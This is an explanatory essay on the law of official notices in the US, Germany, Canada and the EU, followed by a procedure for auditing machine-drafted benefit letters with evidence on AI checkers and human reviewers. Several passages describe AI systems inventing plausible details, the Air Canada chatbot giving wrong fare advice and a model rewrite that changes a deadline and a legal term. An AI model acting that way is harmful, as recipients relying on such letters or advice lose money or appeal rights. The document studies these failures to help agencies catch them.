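American courts judge unclear notices under the constitutional right to due process, which limits how the government may take things away from people. The basic standard comes from *Mullane v. Central Hanover Bank* (1950). A bank had told the beneficiaries of a pooled trust fund about a court case only through a newspaper advertisement, although it knew many of their addresses. The Supreme Court ruled that notice must be "reasonably calculated, under all the circumstances" to inform people and let them object. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Court required "timely and adequate notice detailing the reasons" before a state stops welfare payments.

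The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida recently applied both rulings in its *Findings of Fact & Conclusions of Law* (2026), in the case known as *Chianne D.* The case covered about 500,000 people, mostly children, parents and pregnant women, who had lost Florida Medicaid since March 2023 because of their income. Florida's letters to them gave neither the income it had counted nor the limit it had applied.

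A single letter could also spread its decisions over several sections, each listing family members without indicating which of them it was about. Some letters announced the end of cover for people who were keeping it. Others falsely told families that they would get the "same type of assistance" under a different programme, Medically Needy, which pays only after a person has run up a set amount of medical bills in a month. Some letters cited a law about temporary cash assistance as the basis for ending Medicaid.

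Judge Marcia Morales Howard found that experienced state officials could not always interpret the letters. Florida argued that people could find the missing details through its website, call centre, offices and published rules. But the state had written its policy manual for staff, and Howard came to understand the manual's table of income limits only after hearing a good deal of testimony.

Howard ordered the state to tell people whose cover was ending the household size and income it had counted, the category of Medicaid they had been in, and the reason for any change of category. People must also be able to look up the income limits with all allowances included. Suppose a mother has a countable income of $2,000 a month, the basic limit is $1,800 and her allowances come to $250. Her limit with allowances included is $2,050, so she qualifies. But if she saw only her income and the basic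 limit, she would think the state was right to end her cover.

Asking a language model to rewrite these letters would not have produced a lawful notice. The state's computer system apparently did not save the income limits it had applied or the other categories it had tested each person for. A model asked to explain the decision fully would have lacked this information and might have invented plausible details. According to the State of Florida's *Motion to Stay Injunction Pending Appeal* (2026), the same mainframe has produced the notices for 35 years.

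Howard refused to restore everyone's cover because many of the 500,000 no longer qualified. Instead, the state had to send corrected notices. People could then ask for a hearing, and for cover while they waited for the result. Anyone who did not get a corrected notice in time would have their cover restored until it arrived. The people who had gone without cover therefore bore much of the loss, although the corrected notices had to explain how to claim for past medical bills if the state had made a mistake.

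The appeals court refused in April to suspend the order, according to *Eleventh Circuit Update in Florida Medicaid Notice Case* (2026) by the Florida Health Justice Project, one of the groups representing the families. By July the state had fixed the notices in a matter of months, after saying it could not (Venkatasubban, *Florida said it couldn't fix confusing Medicaid notices*, 2026). The appeals court upheld the ruling on 4 November 2026 (Venkatasubban, *Appeals court upholds ruling that Florida's Medicaid termination notices were unconstitutional*, 2026).

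Other American courts have accepted vaguer letters. In 1981 an appeals court approved stock paragraphs for refusing disability benefits to people who had not yet received any. Courts have also been more lenient when a change in the law cut benefits for everyone at once. Agencies have the strongest duty to give individual reasons when they take away a need-based benefit because of facts about the recipient, since the recipient can check those facts.

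Under the legal standard, a judge decides whether a notice is a reasonable way to inform the people who receive it, and nobody has to show how many of them understood it. Howard relied on her own reading and on testimony from recipients and officials. A letter with every figure she required could satisfy the Constitution, but the reading experiments suggest it could still confuse many readers.

### Wrong advice and public money

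Due process gives Americans a right to adequate notice, but not to money that a wrong notice led them to expect. In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), a retired Navy welder on a disability pension wanted to work overtime as a school bus driver. He asked Navy staff how much he could earn without losing his pension, and they told him about a rule that Congress had already changed. He earned too much under the new rule and lost six months of pension, worth $3,993.

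The Supreme Court ruled against him. Under the Constitution, money leaves the Treasury only as Congress has authorised, so an official's mistake cannot entitle someone to a payment that Congress has not authorised. The majority also worried that if the government had to pay for wrong advice, agencies would give less of it. That concern is weaker for notices, because agencies generally have to send them. The Court did not rule out every claim based on official error, and a dispute like Pintarich's, about a debt the agency had the power to waive, would raise a different question.

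For some deadlines, Congress has passed statutes that make the government bear the loss when a notice is wrong. A taxpayer who disputes a tax bill usually has 90 days from the formal notice to petition the US Tax Court. If the Internal Revenue Service mistakenly puts a later date in the notice, the law treats a petition filed by that date as on time. A date that is too early does not shorten the taxpayer's 90 days, but a taxpayer who trusts it may give up. Social Security rules also allow late appeals for good cause, such as when the agency's action misled the person.

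### The German rule on appeal instructions

Germany has a more general rule for wrong deadlines in section 58 of its Code of Administrative Court Procedure (*Verwaltungsgerichtsordnung*, VwGO). People normally have one month to challenge an official decision, but the month starts only if the authority has told them, in writing or electronically, which remedy they have, which authority or court to file it with, where that body is, and the deadline. If this information is missing or wrong, they generally have a year. The one-year limit does not apply if the authority wrongly told them in writing that they had no remedy, or if events beyond their control made it impossible to act in time.

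Recipients do not have to prove that the error misled them. German courts also treat an instruction as wrong if it contains an addition that could discourage people from challenging the decision. The rule would therefore cover several typical errors in machine-drafted text, such as simplifying "one month" to "four weeks", which is usually shorter, or adding that an objection must include reasons when the law does not require any. Either error would extend a one-month deadline to one year for everyone who received that wording.

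This gives the agency a strong reason to check a few specific sentences. Mistakes are also fairly easy to correct, because the agency can send a proper instruction later and the month then runs from that point. Similar rules apply to tax and social security decisions. However, the protection covers only the time for a challenge, so if the amount is wrong but the appeal instruction is right, the recipient still has to object within a month.

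The German tax code is closer to Justice Kerr's view on the question that divided the judges in *Pintarich*. Under the code, an official decision takes effect with the content the authority communicated to the recipient, though the authority can correct typing mistakes, miscalculations and similar obvious errors. A German court would therefore probably start from the text of a letter like the one in *Pintarich*, and ask whether the mistake was obvious, before considering what the officer had in mind.

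### Reasons that have to make sense

The leading Canadian case on official reasons is *Canada (Minister of Citizenship and Immigration) v. Vavilov* (2019). An official had cancelled the citizenship certificate of Alexander Vavilov, who was born in Toronto to parents who turned out to be Russian spies. The Supreme Court of Canada sided with him and used the case to restate how judges should review official decisions. In most cases, judges ask whether a decision is reasonable, meaning that its reasoning is coherent and justified by the facts and the law. Where officials give written reasons, judges start from those.

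Small slips do not make a decision unreasonable, but a fundamental gap in the reasoning or a serious misunderstanding of the evidence can. The more severe the consequences for the person, the better the reasons have to be. A refusal that attributes an electrician's duties to a health scientist, as one Canadian letter did, would be hard to defend. Even when a court finds a decision unreasonable, it usually sends the case back to the same department to decide again, after the applicant has paid for a lawyer and waited.

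Machine drafting creates a problem for this kind of review that templates did not. Judges use the written reasons to learn how the official reached the decision. If an official decides on a hunch and a model then writes three coherent paragraphs to support the refusal, the reasons may look sound even though nobody followed them. A template's stock phrases are unhelpful, but a judge can at least see that the official explained very little.

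Private companies are easier to hold liable for their software's mistakes than public agencies are. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot on the airline's website wrongly told a grieving customer that he could buy a ticket and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument, found the airline negligent and awarded C$650.88 in damages. The tribunal's rulings do not bind other courts. The case is also a poor guide to official notices, because an airline can compensate a customer from its own money whatever its fare rules provide, whereas a benefits agency needs legal authority to pay.

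### Duties to disclose AI drafting

Article 50(4) of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires an organisation that uses AI to generate or alter text to disclose this if it publishes the text to inform the public on matters of public interest. The rule affects few official notices. It could cover an agency's web page about new benefit rules, but it would not normally cover a letter to one person about that person's benefit, because the letter is not published.

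Article 50(4) also has an exception for text that has had human review or editorial control, provided that a person or organisation takes editorial responsibility for publishing it. Most agencies could meet this condition by having an official check the page. The Act does not specify how thorough the review must be, so an official who skims a draft may meet the wording of the exception without finding a wrong deadline. Each member state decides how far its public authorities can be fined for breaking the Act.

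California's Senate Bill 896, passed in 2024, is aimed at the letters that Article 50(4) leaves out. It covers state agencies that use generative AI to communicate directly with people about government services and benefits. The agency must put an AI disclaimer at the start of a letter, keep it visible throughout a chat, and give it at the beginning and end of a phone call. It must also tell recipients how to contact a human employee. The law fits a letter that software writes and sends by itself better than one that a model reworded and an official then edited, because it is harder to say that the AI communicated "directly" in the second case.

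The contact details give recipients someone to ask, but the disclaimer could weaken their legal position. Justice Kerr's argument for holding the tax office to its letter relied on the fact that nothing had warned Pintarich the letter might be wrong. An agency could claim that a line about AI at the top of the page was such a warning. A court might well reject this, because the same line would appear on thousands of correct letters that people have to be able to act on.

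## How to audit a machine-drafted notice

An agency can usually prevent the loss from a wrong notice most cheaply before the letter goes out, whoever would bear that loss. The procedure below has seven steps, all illustrated with the same invented letter. Nobody has tested the whole procedure on real notices. The evidence for its parts comes mostly from hospitals, where models already draft notes and replies to patients, and where researchers have counted the errors that reviewers miss.

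### The specimen letter

An agency that pays housing support has found an overpayment. Its letter carries the date 4 April, and the law allows thirty days for an appeal. The approved text is:

> We paid you $1,260 in housing support for January to March. You were entitled to $780, because your wages rose in January. You must repay the $480 difference by 4 May. You can appeal against this decision by writing to the address above by 4 May. If you appeal, you do not have to repay anything until we have decided the appeal. You can ask to repay in instalments.

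A model rewrites it in a friendlier tone:

> Your wages rose in January, so we paid you too much housing support. You received $1,260 for January to March but were entitled to $780. You must repay the $480 difference by 4 May. If you think we have made a mistake, you can write to the address above within six weeks and ask us to look at your case again. You can also ask to repay in instalments.

The new version reads more smoothly than the old one, but it contains three errors.

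### Step 1: list the operative elements

Before looking at the draft, someone who knows the law lists the notice's operative elements and where the agency gets each one.

| Operative element | Correct content | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Decision and reason | Overpaid because wages rose in January | Case record |
| Amount | $480 ($1,260 paid, $780 due) | Payment record |
| Duty to repay | Must repay by 4 May | Law and date of letter |
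| Appeal | In writing, to the address above, by 4 May | Law and date of letter |
| Effect of an appeal | No repayment until the agency decides it | Law |
| Instalments | The recipient can ask for them | Agency policy |

The list should come from the law and the records, because the old letter may be wrong. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) describes a similar problem in software for a satellite catalogue. Two separately built programs agreed on seven published counts, but three were wrong, one of them more than four times too high, because both programs misread the catalogue's status codes in the same way.

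### Step 2: lock dates, amounts and appeal instructions

The model should not write dates or amounts. It can leave a named gap, such as APPEAL_DATE, for ordinary software to fill from the agency's records. The software should reject any draft that is missing a gap or has a number, date or length of time outside one. It has to search for words as well as digits, or it would miss the "six weeks" in the specimen. Six weeks from 4 April is 16 May, so someone who trusted the letter and appealed on 10 May would be six days late.

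Exact matching is safer than asking a model to check the dates. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review* (2025), researchers put deliberate errors into a table of information from published studies and asked a model to check it. The model accepted nine of ten wrong publication dates and missed 40 cells whose contents had been swapped between rows or columns. Newer models probably do better, but a program that compares two dates will not miss a mismatch.

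Locked fields also make it easier to lay out the letter well. The Center for Civic Design's *Form letters that actually inform*, which draws on its work with election offices, recommends giving the deadline as a date instead of a number of days and doing any calculations for the reader. Locking does not help if the record is wrong, as it was for many people in Australia's Robodebt scheme.

An agency can lock the whole appeal passage in the same way. The agency in the specimen locked only the dates and amounts because it wanted the model to make the passage sound friendlier, so the later steps have to catch any other changes the model made.

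### Step 3: compare the texts in both directions

The reviewer first checks that the source or the case record supports each statement in the draft. This finds invented details, and would catch "six weeks" if the software had missed it. The reviewer then checks that the draft includes each operative element on the list. This draft omits the effect of an appeal, so someone who cannot afford $480 might borrow the money or decide that an appeal is pointless.

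A reviewer can find omissions in a notice without redoing the drafting, because there is a list of six things to look for. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on legal drafting, argues that the only way to find an omission is to redo the work the tool was meant to do. That may be true of a legal brief, where the missing item could be any of thousands of court rulings.

### Step 4: have a lawyer check changed duties and terms

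A reviewer could miss the third error in both comparisons by reasonably accepting "ask us to look at your case again" as everyday English for an appeal. Suppose the law in this example lets staff reconsider a case at any time but doesn't treat a request to do so as an appeal. The request would not pause repayment or the appeal deadline, so someone who followed the letter's wording could lose the right to appeal while waiting for an answer.

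The lawyer needs to check only the places where the draft has changed a duty ("must", "may", "unless") or a legal term. Software can highlight these, and the lawyer decides whether the new words have the same effect. It is worth having two lawyers check any text that will go to thousands of people, without seeing each other's answers, because the law students who rated simplified insurance clauses disagreed so much.

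### Step 5: test the letter on likely recipients

The agency now has an accurate letter, but people may still misunderstand it. Testers should resemble the people who will receive it, including older people and those who read little, and keep the letter in front of them as they would at home. They answer three questions in their own words:

1. What do you have to do?
2. By when?
3. What can you do if you disagree, and what happens then?

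A small group of testers will usually find common misunderstandings but may miss rare ones. If one reader in five misreads a sentence, the chance that at least one of 15 testers will misread it is 1 − 0.8¹⁵, or about 96%. If one in twenty misreads it, the chance is about 54%.

Suppose six of the 15 testers think they must pay by 4 May even if they appeal. The corrected letter does mention the pause, but two sentences after the demand for money, and these readers took the demand as final. Steps 3 and 4 could not have revealed this, because the approved text has the same order. The agency moves the exception into the demand:

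> You must repay $480 by 4 May, unless you appeal by that date. Your wages rose in January, so you were entitled to $780 in housing support for January to March, but we paid you $1,260. You can appeal against this decision by writing to the address above by 4 May. You will not have to repay anything until we have decided your appeal. You can also ask to repay in instalments.

The lawyer has to see this version too, because a change made after testing can introduce a new error.

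### Step 6: watch what happens after sending

Some errors will get through, so the agency should send a first batch and wait for its appeal period to end before sending the rest. If it sends the old letter to a random part of that batch, it can compare the calls, missed deadlines and appeals that follow each version. The table shows what the agency might see if nobody had caught the three errors.

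| Error in the draft | Step that catches it | Likely sign after sending |
|---|---|---|
| "Within six weeks" instead of 4 May | 2 (locking) | Appeals arrive between 5 and 16 May |
| No mention that an appeal pauses repayment | 3 (comparison) | Fewer appeals, and payments from people who have appealed |
| "Look at your case again" instead of "appeal" | 4 (lawyer) | Letters that ask for another look but do not mention an appeal |

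An agency could mistake the signs in the middle row for success, as in the earlier example of a letter missing its appeals paragraph. It should therefore decide, before sending a notice, to investigate if appeals fall sharply.

The agency also needs to know which letters a model drafted. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) found that the US veterans' health service had no way to label AI-generated records and no specific channel for reporting AI errors. The service could not readily detect patterns of error or investigate their causes. For each notice, the agency should store the source text, the instructions to the model, the model's version, its raw draft and the letter as sent.

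### Step 7: correct the letter and extend the time

When an agency finds an error, it should use those records to find everyone who received the same wording. The correction should quote the wrong sentence, give the right one and set a new deadline that runs from the date of the correction. For example, if the agency corrects the "six weeks" error on 20 May, thirty more days would give people until 19 June. The agency should also reopen appeals that it rejected as late and return money it collected from people who had appealed. Before it starts to use a model, it needs to know whether the law lets it extend deadlines, because otherwise it will have no good way to repair this kind of mistake.

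### What a model-based checker adds

A person cannot read every letter in a large run as carefully as the specimen, so agencies will want a second model to check the first. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to a range of AI systems. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 for about 30 cents a paper, and all the systems together caught 93. Running the same model three times found no extra errors, so a second, different checker is more useful than a second run. However, the best system made 512 comments to catch its 71 errors, and nobody checked how many of the others were false alarms.

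The seven errors that every system missed were all deletions. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, studied this weakness in notes of medical consultations. They made 500 pairs of notes by removing, adding or altering a single fact in one note of each pair. Guessing would pick out the worse note in 50% of pairs. Eight versions of a model judge did so in 79% to 94% of pairs when the fact was added or altered, but in only 50% to 63% when it was removed.

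Asking the judge whether anything was missing from the note hardly helped. The judge did much better when it first listed the facts in the conversation and then checked the note for each one. One version of this method flagged 24.6% of the notes with an omission and 2.7% of the complete notes, and another flagged 36.9% and 6.2%. Both still missed most omissions. The first version also flagged only 3 of 20 notes with an added or altered fact, so it can't replace an ordinary check for false statements.

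A notice should be easier to check, because the agency already has the list of facts to check. The checker can answer six closed questions, such as "Does the letter state that an appeal pauses repayment?", instead of working out some 37 facts from a conversation, as this method did. But the first method caught none of the 33 cases in which a fact was missing from its main place in the note and still appeared elsewhere. A letter that mentions the pause only in a footnote might therefore pass, so the question should also specify where in the letter the information must appear.

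### Why a checker can share the drafter's errors

A second model catches fewer of the first model's mistakes than it would if the two erred independently, because in practice their mistakes overlap. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked at multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. More accurate models overlapped more, even when they came from different companies. Part of the overlap may arise because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, but a second checker needs to reject those answers too.

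Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two checkers accept the same false statement:

shared misses = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false statements that each checker accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their mistakes, which is 0 if the mistakes are independent. Suppose each checker accepts 10% of false statements. If their mistakes were independent, both would accept 10 of every 1,000 false statements. With a correlation of 0.36, both would accept about 42.

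In their tests on 15 models, choosing checkers from different model families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 with one method of reading the models' judgements. But shared misses fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another method they rose slightly. The formula explains why the gain was small. In the example above, the same drop in correlation would still leave 33 shared misses per 1,000, while halving each checker's error rate, with the correlation still at 0.36, would leave about 20. An agency should therefore choose the most accurate checker available and treat a different manufacturer as a smaller advantage.

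*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found a similar overlap between language models and another kind of automatic judge, even with the more expensive version of each. In the specimen, a drafter and a checker could easily agree that "ask us to look at your case again" means "appeal", because people ordinarily use the words that way. The checker needs to be given the legal definition, and the lawyer still has to read the passage.

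An agency should also avoid assuring its checker that the drafts are usually right. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, had an AI reviewer check nine figures in short business briefs that another model had drafted. When the instructions made the drafter seem ten times more reliable than it was, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures on average and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none when it was given the true error rate.

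Letters that a checker passes also need some human review. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates this for American food aid. When the AI caught 60% of the errors it could detect, instead of 80%, reviewing only the flagged cases brought 17 jurisdictions to the target. Adding ordinary review of the other cases raised that number to 25.

### How well people catch errors

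A human check is only useful if the reviewer would notice a mistake. The closest evidence to notices is a study by Biro and colleagues, summarised by Fox and colleagues, in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients that contained planted errors. They caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors, and missed omissions about as often as false statements. In another study, clinicians with the source document beside them found 50.4% of omissions.

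*For the record*, a review of studies of medical dictation and note-taking software, cites a much better result. Human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. But speech recognition often produces a word that makes no sense in its sentence, which is easier to spot than a fluent false statement. The lower catch rates are therefore probably a better guide to machine-drafted letters.

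Reviewers also tend to adopt wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists classified mammograms after seeing a category they believed came from an AI system. The suggestions were right for the first ten images, which built trust, and then wrong for 12 of the next 40. The table gives the share of images the radiologists classified correctly.

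| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

In a study of mammogram reading, expertise helped, but even the most experienced readers did far worse when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The AI was simulated, and reading a mammogram is harder than comparing two dates. Still, the result suggests that officials should record the amount, the deadline and the effect of an appeal from the case file before they see the draft. Software can then compare their answers with the draft.

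Finding one mistake does not keep people alert for long. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people supervised an AI coding agent whose work sometimes contained hidden defects. They resolved 12 of 24 defects in tasks that came straight after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These numbers are small. Participants were often very confident after missing a defect, so asking officials whether they checked carefully won't reveal much.

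Counting reviewers' edits won't show whether they checked a draft carefully. As *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* points out, a draft with few changes may have been accurate, or the reviewer may not have looked closely.

Planting errors directly measures how many a reviewer catches. Suppose an agency slips 40 letters with known errors into a reviewer's normal work, and the reviewer finds 24. The catch rate is 60%, although with only 40 letters the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 45% to 74%. Someone has to keep a list of the planted letters so that none is sent out. The errors should include missing conditions and replaced legal terms, not just wrong amounts. Litvak's first errors were so basic that the AI systems found almost all of them, and he had to delete passages to make the test hard enough.

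A test with planted errors probably overestimates how many real errors reviewers would catch. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), every automatic review system did worse on real mistakes in research papers than on planted ones. The same may be true of people, especially if they know they are being tested and are looking for errors.

### How many letters to check

When a model writes each letter separately, an agency may be able to check only a sample. If a share q of the letters is wrong, the chance that a random sample of n letters contains no errors is (1 − q)ⁿ. Auditors usually look for the highest q that would still give an error-free sample at least a 5% chance. Solving (1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05 shows that this is about 3 ÷ n.

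If an agency checks 300 letters and finds no errors, it can be 95% confident that the true error rate is no higher than about 1%. In a run of 200,000, that could still mean 2,000 wrong letters. To bring the limit down to 0.1%, or 200 letters, the agency would have to check about 3,000 letters and find no errors. One error among the first 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

This calculation assumes that the reviewer catches every error. If the reviewer catches 60% of errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.7%, or some 3,300 letters, even if they find none in a sample of 300.

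A random sample can also miss errors that affect only a small group. Suppose 1,000 of the 200,000 recipients have a legal guardian, and different rules apply to who can appeal for them. A sample of 300 letters would contain one or two of theirs on average, but there is a 22% chance that it would contain none. The audit would then miss the error even if the model got the appeal instructions wrong in all 1,000 letters. The error rate for the whole run would be only 0.5%, so the statement that it is below 1% would still be true.

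The remedy is to divide the run into groups whose letters differ in wording or rules, and sample each group separately. The obvious ways to group them are by language, type of decision and whether there is a guardian. In the Colorado trial, Magesh and colleagues similarly made sure that their 200 cases covered different language preferences and included employers who had replied and employers who had not. If the agency checks 300 of the 1,000 guardianship letters and finds no errors, at most about eight of the 1,000 are likely to be wrong. Doing the same for ten such groups would mean checking 3,000 letters. To estimate the error rate for the whole run, the agency must weight each group's result by the group's size so that small groups don't count for too much.

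Findings from a sample apply only to letters that the same system produced. If the model, its instructions or the benefit rules change, the count has to start again.

Reviewers also need a written definition of an error before they begin. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) had AI models review possible errors in clinical notes. Changing only the instructions to the reviewer raised the share of possible errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. An audit of notices could follow the method in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, in which physicians rated 356 of 7,545 AI-drafted notes for four kinds of error and scored each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it could cause. For notices, reviewers could use the seven kinds of error described earlier and count any error in an operative element as serious.

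*From Process to Evidence* argues that statistical methods do not apply to generated documents at all, because a judgement about one text does not carry over to another. That seems too strong when the same model wrote thousands of letters from the same instructions, since a sample shows roughly how often the system fails. But a low error rate does not help the person whose letter has the wrong deadline. An agency should use sampling to decide whether a system is good enough to use, and still check the operative elements in every letter.

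### Whether review uses up the time saved

Studies of AI-drafted replies to patients suggest that the time savings can be small. According to TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*, researchers at New York University found that the drafts saved clinicians about 20 seconds a reply. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), staff at a New York health system used only 19.4% of the drafts. The software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that received no response, so staff had more text to look through.

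*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted messages and found that clinicians in real pilots nearly always had to edit the drafts and did not consistently save time. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports, from an analysis of 146,000 conversations, that editing a draft may take longer than writing the reply. In the Colorado trial, the tool saved no time overall because officials finished some simple cases faster but lost that time editing drafts for complex ones.

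Lijo's paper shows how to work out when checking is worth the time. Suppose a share q of drafts is wrong, and a reviewer needs κ minutes on average to find the error in a wrong draft. Fixing the error takes R minutes, and missing it wastes c minutes later. Each early minute of checking has a chance of about q ÷ κ of finding an error, and finding one saves c − R minutes. So checking is worth the time only if q is higher than κ ÷ (c − R).

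If an error takes 5 minutes to find, 10 to fix and 600 to deal with when it gets through, the threshold is about 0.85%. If the agency counts only the half-hour phone call that a wrong letter causes, the threshold rises to 5 ÷ (30 − 10), or 25%, and the agency would conclude that it need not check its letters even if one in five were wrong. The recipient bears most of the harm from a missed appeal, so an agency that counts only its own staff time will check far too little.

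In the same model, a reviewer who weighs these costs correctly will spend less time checking as drafts improve, so the share of letters sent with an error stays at the threshold until drafts are good enough to need no checking. Until then, a better language model would speed up the work without making the letters more accurate. Making errors quicker to find does reduce the number that get through. If a list of operative elements beside the draft cut the average search from 5 minutes to 1, the threshold would fall from 0.85% to about 0.17%. These figures depend on simplifying assumptions, such as at most one serious error per draft, and nobody has measured them for notices.

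### The case for keeping templates

All three errors in the specimen were in the passage about appeals, and a fixed paragraph would have prevented them. The agency could still have used a model to rewrite the template once, checked the result with the steps above and then used the approved wording for everyone.

Auditing one template takes far less time than reviewing every letter. In the simulations cited in *For the record*, clinicians took 4.5 minutes on average to edit an AI-drafted note. At that speed, reviewing 200,000 individually drafted letters would take 15,000 hours, or about nine people working full time for a year. Even a very thorough audit of one template, with two lawyers and several rounds of reader tests, should take a few hundred hours at most.

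Software can often supply the facts missing from a vague template without using a language model. That weakens the main argument for free drafting, which is that templates are often vague, as the Canadian visa refusals and Florida's Medicaid letters were. The Center for Civic Design recommends separate letters for different problems, with the computer inserting the right message for each person. An agency with twenty common reasons for an overpayment could write and test an explanation for each one.

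Free drafting is most useful for reasons that depend on evidence standard paragraphs cannot anticipate, such as why an official did not accept a particular medical report. The model can draft that explanation for an official to check against the file, while the decision, amount, deadline and appeal instructions stay fixed. The free passage should not mention what the recipient must do or by when.
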